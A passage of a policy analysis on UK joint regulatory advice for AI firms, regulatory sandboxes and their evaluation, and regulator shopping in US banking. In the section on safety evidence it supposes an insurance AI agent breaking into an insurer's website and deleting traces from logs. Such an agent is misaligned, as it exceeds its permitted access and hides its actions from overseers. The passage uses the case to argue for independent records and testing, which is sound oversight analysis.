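Set-up accounts for £256,009 of the total. A permanent service would spread that over several years, but the saving would be modest. If the Hub had run for a second year at the same running cost and helped another 20 companies, the average over both years would have fallen only to about £57,000 per company. Most of the money went on running the service, mainly on the regulators' own staff, so the cost per company would fall much further if the same team handled more questions.

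The case studies could change the figures more. If each of the eight had answered the question of ten other companies, so that those companies did not need to apply, the Hub would have helped 100 companies for about £12,700 each. The DRCF says that the case studies reached additional businesses, but not how many. For most of the pilot, however, other companies could not learn from applicants' answers. The ICO, the CMA and Ofcom sent the advice behind the DRCF's *AI and Online Forums* (2024) in December 2024, eight months after the Hub opened, and the DRCF (2025) published its first case study only on 10 February 2025.

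Demand was low, with only 30 companies applying all year, even though the service was free and a marketing campaign drew 3.1 million views on LinkedIn and increased web searches for the Hub by 197%. The DRCF blames the timing of the launch and poor awareness of the forum, and says applications picked up after the campaign. Some companies may also have stayed away because they did not want to describe a doubtful product to four regulators, or because they could not wait months for a reply. The DRCF reports no evidence from companies that considered applying and decided against it.

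Most applicants were small or very small businesses, so the pilot is little guide to whether frontier developers would use such a service.

### Why the answers took so long

Replies took 93 to 169 days, so even the quickest missed the eight-week target by 37 days, and the slowest took three times as long as planned. The DRCF gives only this range, so we can't tell whether a typical company waited closer to three months or five. The target ran from the day the regulators accepted a question. If the DRCF measured the actual times from the same day, companies waited longer in total, because the regulators first had to read each application and often ask for more information.

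Several of the delays came from dealing with four organisations. Each had its own procedure for approving advice, and the regulators disagreed about how much risk to take when commenting on new technology. A lawyer at one regulator may be willing to write that a product "is unlikely" to need authorisation, while a lawyer at another will only list the relevant rules, so someone has to negotiate wording that both will sign.

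This problem gets worse as more bodies join. If each regulator independently approved seven in ten drafts without changes, a draft that needed two approvals would go through unchanged about half the time. One that needed four would do so about a quarter of the time, and one that also needed AISI's approval about one time in six. The real rates are unknown, but each added approval makes it less likely that a draft will go through unchanged. A front door that linked AISI to the sector regulators should therefore require approval from only some of the bodies that contribute to each answer.

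Other delays would have happened even if each regulator had advised separately. Some applicants did not know the rules well enough to ask a clear question, so officials had to help them rewrite it. Some were hard to schedule meetings with. On some subjects, the regulators were still writing their general guidance and did not want to give one company advice that they might soon contradict in public. The law was also changing quickly. In Business H's case, the CMA explained consumer protection provisions that had come into force only four days earlier, and the FCA explained a boundary that it planned to change.

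The promise of an answer in eight weeks made the delays look worse. In its FAQ, the DRCF called the eight-week figure indicative and warned that complex questions might take longer. But Innovate UK Business Connect's *How the DRCF AI and Digital Hub can support business growth* advertised "Prompt Responses" and told successful applicants they would hear back eight weeks after acceptance. The evaluators found that some companies had hoped for faster answers than the regulators could give.

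Separate advice might have been faster. A company might need answers from three regulators, which take 20, 30 and 40 days to prepare them. If it writes to all three on the same day, it gets the first answer on day 20 and the last on day 40. A joint reply needs all three answers, and the regulators must then agree on the wording. If that takes another 15 days, the company waits 55 days and hears nothing until then.

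But a company that doesn't know the rules may write to one regulator, learn from its answer that it needs another, and so on, in which case it would wait 90 days. The joint reply is much quicker for this company, and the Hub probably had several applicants like it. In the DRCF's *Regulation isn't a roadblock*, one applicant said the Hub "extended my questions into areas I didn't know I needed to ask about." A well-advised company gains less from a joint service, because it can write to all the regulators at once.

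The regulators changed how they worked during the year. They spoke to applicants earlier to clarify their questions, shared rough drafts sooner so that disagreements came out before the end, and began writing each case study before finishing the response. The DRCF says these changes sped up the work, but it does not give separate times for early and late applications.

### What the evaluators concluded

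The DRCF commissioned an outside evaluation from the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services (CSES). CSES relied on interviews, documents and feedback from those involved. Companies told CSES that they understood the rules better, felt more confident and had saved time and money. One had decided to concentrate on the UK market after the Hub advised it. Another said that without the Hub it would have launched in the UK without knowing which regulations existed.

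These benefits are believable for a small company, but the evidence comes from people who had chosen to apply and received free help. Without a group of similar companies that did not get this help, there is no way to tell how many applicants would have found the answers anyway, from a lawyer or the regulators' websites.

Officials also liked the pilot. They said it had improved relations between the regulators, and one wrote that it helped them see themselves "not just as enforcers, but as enablers." That remark might not reassure someone who wants several independent overseers, although there is no evidence that the Hub made regulators slower to act against companies.

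The DRCF says the regulators were still working towards fully cohesive responses, an ambition "yet to be realised." Each accepted applicant received an answer covering every issue on which the regulators could offer a position. There may have been issues on which they could not, and a company might easily mistake silence on those for reassurance. The DRCF does not report how often the regulators' first drafts contradicted each other, or how often the final answer removed the contradiction. These figures would be the most direct evidence on whether a front door reduces inconsistency, and the staff who negotiated the drafts may be able to reconstruct some of them.

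In its conclusion, the DRCF describes the pilot's advice as timely. Its own figures do not support this.

CSES recommended that the Hub continue on a slightly larger scale. Its proposals included a simpler application form, tools to help companies write their questions, plainer language and better publicity. It also wanted staff to sort questions by topic on arrival and to treat simple ones differently from complex ones. Treating simple questions differently would probably help most with speed. A company that needs two regulators to confirm which of their published rules apply should not have to wait behind one whose product raises a new legal question.

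The evaluators also recommended making the eight-week limit more flexible, which would make the promise more accurate but would not speed up answers. They thought the best value would come from combining an improved Hub with other services, such as regulatory sprints, in which officials and companies work together on one problem for a short period. The law firm Freshfields welcomed the emphasis on sprints because a slow, fixed procedure does not suit companies that build and revise products quickly.

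### From single firms to guidance for everyone

The DRCF launched a successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub, on 10 October 2025, the day it published its account of the pilot. The Hub takes one subject at a time and starts with questions from regulators as well as companies. Its first subject was agentic AI, meaning systems that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The DRCF asked companies, academics and civil society groups what problems the existing rules caused. It then held a webinar, policy sessions and roundtables in London and Edinburgh.

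In April 2026 the DRCF (2026) published eight lessons from these meetings. Companies wanted the regulators to be consistent with each other and to set common standards for a customer's whole journey, from giving an agent a task to complaining about the result. They said AI agents act faster than people can check them. One suggestion was that an agent's permission should expire when it finishes its task, so an agent asked to find a mortgage would stop once the customer has one. Small companies said data protection rules took a long time to understand.

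Most of this is information flowing from companies to regulators, whereas in the original Hub it flowed mainly from regulators to companies. The participants also included Salesforce and Skyscanner, which are much larger than the pilot's typical applicant and sent comments for publication. Events like these may be a better way than an advice form to reach large developers, who have views on policy and seldom need an official to explain data protection to them.

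The regulators also published the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) on 31 March 2026. It gives the example of a shopping assistant that could raise concerns under data protection, network security, financial, online safety, competition and consumer law at once. All four regulators agreed that existing law covers AI agents. But the paper says it does not represent the policy of any of them, and a footnote adds that it does not try to settle a common definition of agentic AI. A company could use the paper to learn which regulators might take an interest in its product, but not what they would require.

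The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the regulators planned to cooperate. They published it on 30 October 2026, 385 days after asking for views. That is more than twice as long as the Hub's slowest reply to a single company took, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the statement serves every company in the market rather than answering one request.

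Within weeks the regulators issued further instructions, some jointly and some alone. They wrote to ministers on 16 November about agents and what they expected of the firms selling them. On 23 November the FCA set out its own expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents arrange loans, make payments or invest for customers.

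This is a reasonable way to divide the work. The four regulators can agree that the law applies, and the FCA can then explain what financial law requires in more detail than the other three would want to approve. But a company building a shopping agent still has to read several documents and spot any conflicts itself.

Ofcom and the ICO have given both private and public advice on age checks for websites, which allows a closer comparison of the two. In February 2025 they advised one company in the DRCF's *Ensuring Highly Effective Age Assurance on a User-to-User Service* (2025). In March 2026 Ofcom and ICO officials published a joint statement on the same subject for everyone. It sets out a common approach, then lists the duties under online safety law and data protection law separately.

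Age assurance needs a joint answer because two sets of law apply to it. Online safety law requires some services to use a highly effective method to keep children away from material such as pornography and content about suicide. Data protection law limits how much a service can find out about its visitors to do this. According to RPC's *Ofcom and ICO joint statement on age assurance*, the regulators let companies choose a method suited to their risks, such as estimating age from a face or using a digital identity, as long as it is necessary and proportionate and complies with data protection law. Thousands of sites need this guidance, and answering each one privately at the Hub's prices would be far too expensive.

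Public guidance is also fairer. One of the Hub's applicants said the advice had given it "a competitive edge", but its competitors, who also pay taxes, did not get the same benefit until the case studies appeared, and perhaps not even then.

General guidance is therefore the better main product for questions that many companies share, but regulators can agree on a general statement by leaving out the awkward cases. The conflict between the CMA's and the ICO's advice to Business H only appears when somebody proposes a specific product that reformats text for dyslexic tenants. A small advice service could find such cases and pass them to the people who write the guidance. The regulators may already have worked this way once, since their private advice on age checks came 13 months before the public statement, but the dates alone do not prove that the advice shaped the statement.

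Public guidance has little advantage in reach among frontier AI developers, because there are only a few of them. It is still useful to the thousands of banks, hospitals and shops that build on their models and share many of the same questions.

### An NHS service and an EU help desk

Regulators elsewhere have relied more on published guidance from the start. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, which opened to the public in 2023, covers health and social care in the NHS. Four bodies run it. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, decides whether software counts as a medical device. The Health Research Authority oversees research involving patients, NICE assesses whether treatments and technologies are worth using, and the Care Quality Commission inspects the organisations that provide care. Their website has one set of guidance for companies that develop AI products and another for the hospitals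 and surgeries that buy them.

These four have an easier task than the DRCF's members. A company making software to read X-rays meets them at different stages, so the service can mostly tell it what to do next. The DRCF's regulators may all have something to say about a single message from a shopping assistant, and a list of steps works less well when two regulators disagree about the same step.

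The European Commission opened its AI Act Service Desk on 8 October 2025, two days before the DRCF launched its Thematic Hub. The desk has a website where companies can search the AI Act and use a tool to check which duties apply to them. They can also send questions to a team of experts, who answer in cooperation with the AI Office. The replies explain the law informally and do not bind a court.

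The desk answers for one institution about one law, so it avoids the DRCF's main source of delay, which is getting four regulators to approve the text. But national authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI products, and they may read the law differently from the desk. A company could get a quick, clear answer from Brussels and a different one from an inspector in Lisbon. This risk is smaller for frontier models, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models itself and the desk works alongside the officials who would act on the rules it explains. No member of the DRCF or the NHS service has power over the release of a frontier model.

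Counts of visitors or questions would not show which of the three works best, because a visitor who reads one web page gets something very different from a company that waits five months for a legal analysis. Reply times would be comparable only for questions that a person had to answer, measured from the day the company sent them.

### How to find out whether joint advice is better

A trial could show whether joint advice is faster than separate replies. Regulators would randomly choose which eligible applications receive joint advice, and each regulator would answer the rest separately through its normal channels. Staff would record the days from submission to the last answer the company needed, along with the time spent on clarifying the question, drafting and approval. If joint answers took longer only because of approval, the regulators would know to fix that step. The FCA and the ICO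 already advise innovative companies separately, so their past reply times would be an easy first comparison, although the questions they receive may be simpler.

Consistency is harder to measure, because somebody has to decide what counts as a conflict. One method would be to give the same question to each regulator separately and then to a joint team of different staff. Independent lawyers could read the separate answers and mark every point where a company could not follow them all. They could then check whether the joint answer resolves each conflict, mentions it without resolving it, or leaves it out. Without this check, a joint answer that omitted the disputed points would look consistent.

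The trial would need more cases than the pilot produced. If one question in ten led to a real conflict between regulators, there would be a 39% chance that none of the pilot's nine full responses involved one. It would take 29 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one conflict, and many more to compare the two methods with confidence. The regulators could get enough cases sooner by writing realistic test questions themselves, including some about products built on frontier models, and sending them through both routes.

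Judging the advice would also require tracking the companies afterwards. If a company followed the advice and a regulator later objected to the feature it covered, the advice would have failed, even if it came promptly.

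## What regulatory sandboxes have achieved and how it was measured

In the DRCF's pilot, officials judged products from what the companies wrote about them. A regulatory sandbox also lets officials watch a product in use, often by real customers. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) counted 57 jurisdictions with at least one sandbox. The FCA's sandbox was the first and has the best evidence. It admitted its first financial firms in November 2016. But economists have mostly studied how much money those firms raised, which is weak evidence of whether their customers came to harm.

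### Guidance, supervised testing and waivers

Software that reads X-rays shows how much sandboxes can differ. UK radiation law makes an identifiable, registered professional responsible for interpreting each scan, so a hospital cannot leave the reading to software. This example comes from *AI Growth Lab* (2025), in which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) calls for evidence on the proposed Lab.

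In a sandbox that offers only guidance, officials would explain the rule to the software's maker and perhaps suggest a design that complies with it, but they would not produce any new evidence of how well the software reads scans.

In a sandbox with supervised testing, a hospital would run the software on its patients' scans while officials followed the results. A radiologist would still sign every report. The trial could show how often the software and the radiologist disagree. A mistake by the software would reach a patient only if the radiologist missed it too.

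With a waiver, the hospital could let the software report some scans alone. This is the most direct way to find out what happens when nobody checks its reports, but it is also the only version in which patients depend entirely on the software being right.

The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a pamphlet for businesses, counts only schemes that suspend or modify legal requirements as regulatory sandboxes and calls the rest advisory. The FCA's sandbox falls somewhere in between, because the FCA can relax some of its own rules for a trial but cannot suspend an Act of Parliament.

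### From application to exit at the FCA

Between 2016 and 2019, 375 firms applied to the FCA's sandbox and it accepted 118, in five groups of about 25. Applicants had to offer a genuine innovation that would benefit UK consumers, show that they needed the FCA's help, and provide a testing plan with clear criteria for success. They also needed safeguards, including a way to compensate customers. Firms of any size or age could apply, so Lloyds and HSBC took part as well as start-ups. The FCA excluded a few activities, including taking deposits and underwriting insurance.

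Each successful firm got a case officer, who helped it design the test, pointed out the rules that applied and guided it through the paperwork for authorisation. Once the FCA had authorised it, the firm could offer its product to a limited number of customers. The firm reported regularly on how the technology was working and on its own compliance with its legal duties. After six months it submitted a final report and left, and could apply for permanent authorisation. The FCA did not insure customers against losses from the products on trial.

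### Did the firms raise more money?

Cornelli and colleagues matched the firms in the sandbox with data on investment deals from the start of 2014 to the middle of 2019. After removing large companies and firms with incomplete records, they had 56 left.

Comparing these firms with other start-ups would be misleading, because the FCA chose firms with promising products, and investors might have backed those firms anyway. The researchers therefore compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later. Both groups had passed the FCA's selection, so they differed mainly in whether they had entered yet. The researchers also controlled for fixed differences between firms and for market-wide changes.

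Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital over the two years after entering the sandbox, or roughly $700,000 on the average deal. The chance that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose by about half, from 6.1% to 9.2%. Most of this gain came in the first year, and it had disappeared after about two. If it had lasted the full two years, and each quarter were independent, the chance of raising money at least once would have risen from about 40% to 54%.

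The 15% figure needs care because it comes from a calculation whose result depends on the unit of currency. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logs. Suppose a sandbox increases a firm's chance of a $1 million deal by three percentage points a quarter. This method would give an increase of about 41% with amounts in dollars, 21% in thousands of dollars and 2% in millions. A different statistical model that handles zeros without this step gave an effect of similar size, so the finding does not rest on the logs alone. The increase in the chance of raising money is still easier to interpret.

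Comparing early with late entrants accounts for differences between firms the FCA accepted and firms it rejected, but not for a firm's choice of when to apply. A firm might apply just as its product became ready for sale, when investors would have been interested anyway, or it might delay raising money until it could mention the sandbox.

To check for this, the researchers compared the different groups of firms and found them broadly similar in age, revenue and past fundraising. Firms about to enter were not already raising more than the rest. When the researchers matched 54 of the sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered, they again found an increase of about 15%. They also compared investors in the same firm in the same quarter, to rule out changes that would affect all of a firm's investors, such as a better product or a new manager. The increase after entry was larger among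 foreign and first-time investors, who know less about a firm and have more reason to value a regulator's scrutiny.

Given these checks, the sandbox probably had a real effect on funding, though the researchers warn that entry was not random. Their evidence on survival is weaker because it includes no comparison with later entrants. About 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in 2022, against 60% of the matched firms, but some of the difference may reflect the FCA's skill at picking firms.

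### A second study of the same sandbox

In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Oxford researchers Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) re-examined the first five groups and reached a different conclusion. They paired each sandbox start-up with a fast-growing company from the same industry, founded in the same year. They then tested whether sandbox firms did better than their pairs, and better after entry than before.

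The sandbox firms were already stronger than the comparison firms. They had about 22 employees on average, compared with 11, and raised money in 17% of quarters, compared with 13%. The researchers found no statistically significant change in fundraising or size after firms entered the sandbox. In the raw figures, firms raised money in 20% of quarters before entry and 16% afterwards. The researchers concluded that the sandbox mainly identifies good companies and does little to speed up their growth.

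The two studies conflict less than they seem to. With 38 sandbox firms in their fundraising sample, Hellmann and colleagues estimated that entry lowered a firm's quarterly chance of raising money by 1.4 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6, so it includes the 3-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found. It excludes a proportional rise of 50%, which would be about 10 points for the firms in Hellmann's sample because they started from a much higher base. Either the benefit is smaller for firms that investors already like, or one of the estimates is off.

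The Oxford researchers also found that two to three quarters after a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry, and after a year others in the industry raised more money. One possible reason is imitation. For example, the FCA once agreed that a crowdfunding platform could let investors certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same arrangement. If this explanation is right, the public gets more from a sandbox when the regulator publishes what it agreed with each firm.

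Neither study measured harm to consumers. A lender whose app hid its late fees could raise capital, survive for years and hold a patent, and so count as a success on every measure in both studies. To judge safety, researchers would need data on complaints, customer losses, compensation and later enforcement action for both sandbox firms and similar firms outside the sandbox. Cornelli and colleagues say that too little time had passed to judge the effects on consumers.

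### The MHRA's AI Airlock and the FCA's AI Live Testing

The medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox for AI medical devices called the AI Airlock. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock*, a pilot covering four products closed in April 2025, and the second phase involved seven developers and examined three regulatory problems. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* describes the aim as learning how current regulation works in practice and where it might change.

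TORTUS, which makes software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes, took part in the second phase. A tool that only takes dictation faces lighter rules than one that influences a patient's treatment, and a note-taker can move from the first category towards the second as its maker adds features. According to DSIT's call for evidence, the MHRA also wanted to explore how much checking such tools need each time their developers update the underlying model, which they want to do often.

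Philips, a maker of medical equipment, tested a feature that uses generative AI to write summaries of radiology reports, according to *MHRA*, the Datasphere Initiative's profile of the sandbox. The profile also reports that funding came in annual cycles, so staff had to deliver quickly and could not plan far ahead. This is awkward for a sandbox meant to study how a device behaves after several updates. The MHRA has since secured three more years of funding and is planning a third phase.

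The main results so far are about the rules themselves. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) describes the Airlock as a way to identify what works in current regulation and what should change, and the Airlock's lessons went to a national commission on AI in healthcare. A trial can help the MHRA by showing that a rule is unclear, even if the device does not help patients. The published reports include an independent evaluation of the programme. The MHRA says the reports are not formal guidance, so developers outside the scheme can learn from them how officials think about a problem but cannot rely on them as they could on published rules.

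The FCA's AI Live Testing is closer to supervised testing in the ordinary sense. It is for financial firms that already have a working prototype and want to use it with customers soon. The FCA says it wants to help firms escape "POC paralysis", its term for getting stuck at the proof-of-concept stage. *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (FCA, 2026) names the company Advai as the FCA's technical partner.

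The FCA planned two groups of about five to ten firms each, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA Feedback Statement 25/5* (2025). The first started in October 2025 and the second began testing in April 2026. Testing ends by the end of 2026, and the FCA (2026) expects to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so there are no results yet. The FCA reports that applications to its sandbox and a related advice service rose by 49% in a year, which shows that firms want the help but doesn't measure whether their AI products are safe.

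### The EU's protection from fines

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. A company and the authority agree a plan for developing and testing an AI system before it goes on sale, and the authority then guides the company and supervises the work. At the end, it writes a report the company can use to help show that its product complies. If a serious risk emerges and the company can't reduce it, the authority may stop the test.

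Under the article, a company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine for breaking the AI Act, a protection the DRCF's Hub did not offer. The protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them actively took part in supervising the test and gave guidance. A hospital supplier therefore has a reason to involve the data protection authority from the beginning. The company still has to pay for any damage its test causes to other people.

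This gives companies a good reason to be candid, but it also makes bad guidance more harmful. If officials overlook a flaw and the company follows their guidance, nobody can fine the company for the result. The safeguard works only if the officials understand the product about as well as the people who built it. Article 57 is also written for AI systems, such as hiring or triage tools, and fits them better than the general-purpose models they are built on.

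In 2026 the EU agreed amendments to the AI Act that moved the deadline for member states to open their sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The amendments also postponed the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, companies will have four months to use it before those rules apply, which is less time than the FCA allows for a single test.

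### The UK's AI Growth Lab

The AI Growth Lab, which the British government proposed on 21 October 2025, would go beyond advice by running sandboxes that suspend specified rules for a limited time. In its call for evidence, DSIT proposed that Parliament let ministers create each sandbox by secondary legislation, which Parliament scrutinises less closely than a full Act. A participating firm would hold a licence with its own safeguards, and the Lab could end a trial at any point. If a trial went well, ministers might make the rule change permanent, also by secondary legislation.

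DSIT supported the plan with two figures from a 2023 OECD report: participants were expected to receive 6.6 times more investment than they would without a sandbox, and sandboxes can bring products to market 40% faster. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the controlled studies of the FCA's sandbox, one of which found 15% more investment and the other no significant increase. If it comes from comparing sandbox firms with ordinary ones, much of the gap would exist because the FCA selected stronger firms. DSIT also used the 40% figure, which comes from the FCA's innovation programme, as evidence that changing statutes brings exceptional returns. But the FCA's sandbox cannot change statutes, so its record is evidence for supervision and advice.

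DSIT wanted "red lines", meaning laws that no sandbox could suspend, and intended them to include consumer protection, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. Yet one of its leading examples of a law the Lab might suspend was the radiation law that requires a professional to take responsibility for each scan, which DSIT describes as protection for patients. Either the red lines cover this law and the Lab cannot run the trial, or "safety provisions" means something narrower than most readers would assume.

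In March 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell asked the government to confirm that the sandbox could never modify safety obligations (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Lloyd replied that the Lab would have safeguards built in. That is different from barring the sandbox from modifying safety obligations, because the people who run a trial can usually adjust its safeguards.

In the call for evidence, a Lab run by central government would also draw on AISI's knowledge of advanced AI to anticipate new products. DSIT thought the version with lead regulators would suit heavily regulated sectors better. The scheme that opened in 2026 was more modest than either version.

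On 8 June the UK government announced an advisory Growth Lab for legal services. *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* names the four bodies that support it: the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers, the Legal Services Board and the ICO. AISI is not among them. Firms that take part receive no approval and must still follow all the usual rules. The Lab therefore closely resembles the DRCF's Hub, but it gives firms continuing help with a trial, whereas the Hub gave them a single document.

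The UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab* (2026) opened for applications on 3 August. MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026) reports that the first group will have about 10 to 12 participants, who will get free help for up to nine months. Applications closed on 27 September, so a firm that takes the full nine months cannot finish before late June 2027.

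The power to suspend rules depends on the Regulating for Growth Bill, which the government announced in the King's Speech in May 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) reports that in September the Chancellor, John Healey, said the new powers would be ready to use in 2027. Until Parliament grants them, the Growth Lab can advise a law firm but cannot suspend a statute for it. Ministers could have the powers before the Lab has any results to guide their use.

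The powers would also reach well beyond AI. The government's July pamphlet gives medicines, autonomous ships and AI as examples, and HM Treasury adds delivery robots and defence technology. Under the process in the pamphlet, somebody identifies a law that blocks an innovation, the government legislates for a sandbox, and only then can businesses apply. A firm with a finished product and no existing sandbox to join might wait a long time.

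In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Carr (2026) thinks the Bill has a reasonably good chance of helping regulation adapt faster, provided ministers really can make successful changes permanent quickly. He also expects it to make the rules more complex, which he considers the biggest cost of British regulation. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026), a paper for King's College London, goes further and proposes a statutory UK Innovation Office to oversee trials under modified rules in every sector and make sure the government reforms the rules when a trial succeeds.

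### Who gets in, and which rules give way

The FCA's entry test is based on novelty, benefit to consumers and a need for help. Those are sensible criteria for a start-up, and the FCA also required safeguards, but a firm could pass without independent evidence of how often its product fails. That matters more for AI, because a developer may not know how often its own system fails. An applicant with a polished demonstration and a careful lawyer might look safer than one that had tested its product thoroughly and reported the failures.

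Defenders of sandboxes can answer that a trial exists to produce this evidence, so a regulator that requires it for entry would exclude the firms that most need to be watched. This argument works for a budgeting app, where a small trial can do only limited damage. It is weaker for an agent that can act on other people's computers, because a limit on the number of customers doesn't limit what the agent does to everyone else. Officials could ask more of applicants as the possible damage grows, and require a laboratory test before any live trial of the most capable products.

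The criticism that sandboxes have been poorly evaluated is harder to answer. The FCA publishes the names of the firms it accepts but not those it rejects, so researchers cannot compare firms that narrowly got in with firms that narrowly missed. That comparison would account for selection bias much better than matching firms on age and location. The FCA could give researchers the names of rejected firms in confidence, which would spare the firms embarrassment. The Growth Lab could go further and choose at random when it has more suitable applicants than places.

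American critics make the broader accusation that AI sandboxes are a pretext for loosening rules in general. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies ask the White House science office to arrange temporary waivers of federal rules that hold back their AI products. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says the bill would create an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation "under the guise of promoting innovation".

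Cruz answered that a sandbox is not a free pass and that companies in it would still have to follow the law, but a waiver changes what the law requires of them. Whether the critics are right depends on which rules can be waived, who can refuse a request, and whether a waiver ends if nobody renews it. Almost any company can add some AI to its product, so a bill that lets every "AI product" ask for relief from any rule could become a general exemption. The British plan has better protection on paper, because the legislation would list the rules that nobody may suspend. But its powers already cover far more than AI, so it also matters how those powers are limited.

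Governments can also use sandboxes to test new obligations before adopting them. *AI Growth Lab Consultation* (2025), from the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, describes a sandbox of this kind for workplaces. An employer might, for example, have to explain every automated shift change to its staff for three months, while researchers record what this costs and whether staff find it useful. A government that used sandboxes both to relax rules and to test new ones would be less open to the charge that they exist to remove rules.

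### What would count as evidence about safety

To produce evidence about safety, a sandbox would have to record harm as carefully as investors record money. Officials and the firm would agree before the trial what counts as a serious failure and how many failures would end the trial. If they decide afterwards, a firm that has spent six months on a product is likely to argue that each failure was an exception.

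Suppose the insurance assistant joins a sandbox. Its model sometimes breaks into an insurer's website after a rejected purchase, but nobody sees a break-in in a trial of 2,000 purchases. By a simple statistical rule, something that has not happened in a number of independent tries could still have a true rate as high as three divided by that number, which here is 1.5 in 1,000. If half a million people then use the assistant once each, there could be 750 break-ins.

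Most purchases in the trial also can't reveal the fault, because it could appear only when an insurer rejects a purchase. If insurers reject one purchase in 20, only 100 of the 2,000 purchases would test for it. Officials would learn more by arranging 3,000 rejections on a copy of an insurer's site. If the assistant never broke in, they could say that it does so in at most about one rejection in 1,000, and no customer or insurer would have been at risk. Ordinary use in a sandbox is good at revealing common problems that nobody thought of, while deliberate tests are better for rare and serious ones.

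Somebody other than the firm should collect part of the record, because an agent that breaks into a website might also delete the traces from the firm's own logs. The insurers' server records would be a better source. The record should also include which version of the model was running. If the supplier replaces the model in month four, the first three months of evidence apply to a version no longer in use, and the deliberate tests need repeating.

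When a product replaces a person, the useful comparison is between its mistakes and that person's. Suppose radiologists miss 3% of fractures and the software misses 2%. A trial that gave some scans to radiologists and others to the software would need about 3,800 scans with a fracture in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. It would need fewer if both read the same scans. A sandbox limited to one hospital and six months might not collect enough, and its officials would do better to run the trial across several hospitals than to report a result that chance could explain.

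Evaluators would need to follow the firm's customers after the trial ends, because a person who bought unsuitable insurance may find out only when the insurer refuses a claim two years later. The regulator should publish, as well as the successes, the trials it stopped and the firms that dropped out, since a list of graduates shows only the products that did well.

Even a careful trial of the assistant would test the model in only one use, so it would not show whether the same model helps people outside the trial write malware or plan an attack. For that, officials would need tests of the model itself, like those AISI runs, repeated whenever the developer released a new version.

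## Does one entry point stop firms choosing the most lenient regulator?

Tests like these protect the public only if firms cannot avoid them by moving to an authority that doesn't require them. Since joint advice doesn't change which authorities oversee a firm, the best evidence comes from American banking and European data protection, where firms could influence who oversaw them.

### When a firm can shop

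Forum shopping is possible only when firms can choose their regulator and some regulators are stricter than others, which can happen even where the rules are identical. The problem gets worse when an authority gains from attracting firms, for example because they pay its fees. A lenient authority then grows, and stricter ones come under pressure to relax to keep their firms. Critics call this a race to the bottom.

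Companies in the DRCF's pilot could not avoid stricter rules by choosing a lenient regulator, because the four regulators' rules apply together. A favourable answer from the ICO would not have excused Business H, the maker of accessibility software, from the FCA's rules. The regulators also earned no fees from applicants. The pilot therefore provides very little evidence about forum shopping.

A company can still describe its product so that it seems to fall outside one regulator's remit, and a front door might help a little with this. A firm might tell the FCA that its software offers only general facts about money and tell the ICO that it studies each user's debts to find a suitable loan. If the firm had to describe the product once, on one form, both regulators would see the same account.

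### How American banks choose a supervisor

An American bank needs a charter, or licence to operate, and the type of charter determines who supervises it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with national charters. Banks with state charters are supervised by both their state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank joins the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Until 2011, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) also supervised thrifts, which are savings institutions that mostly lent for housing.

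Banks can switch between state and national charters. Chase Manhattan took a state charter in 1995, and its successor, JPMorgan Chase, returned to a national one in 2004. Defenders of the system argue that choice lets a bank escape an overbearing regulator and pushes officials to drop pointless rules. They also argue that state officials know the local economy better.

It is hard to tell whether one supervisor is more lenient than another, because banks choose their supervisors. If federal examiners give worse ratings on average, they may simply see worse banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a rule that followed the Riegle Act of 1994. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting the same state-chartered bank, every 12 or 18 months depending on its size. Because the calendar decides whose turn it is, a bank in trouble is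 no more likely to get one kind of examiner than the other. The paper compares the ratings that state and federal examiners gave each bank between 1996 and 2010. Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5, and only banks rated 1 or 2 are in the rotation.

Federal and state examiners applied the same rating system to the same banks, but federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 69% of those to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal decisions. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion.

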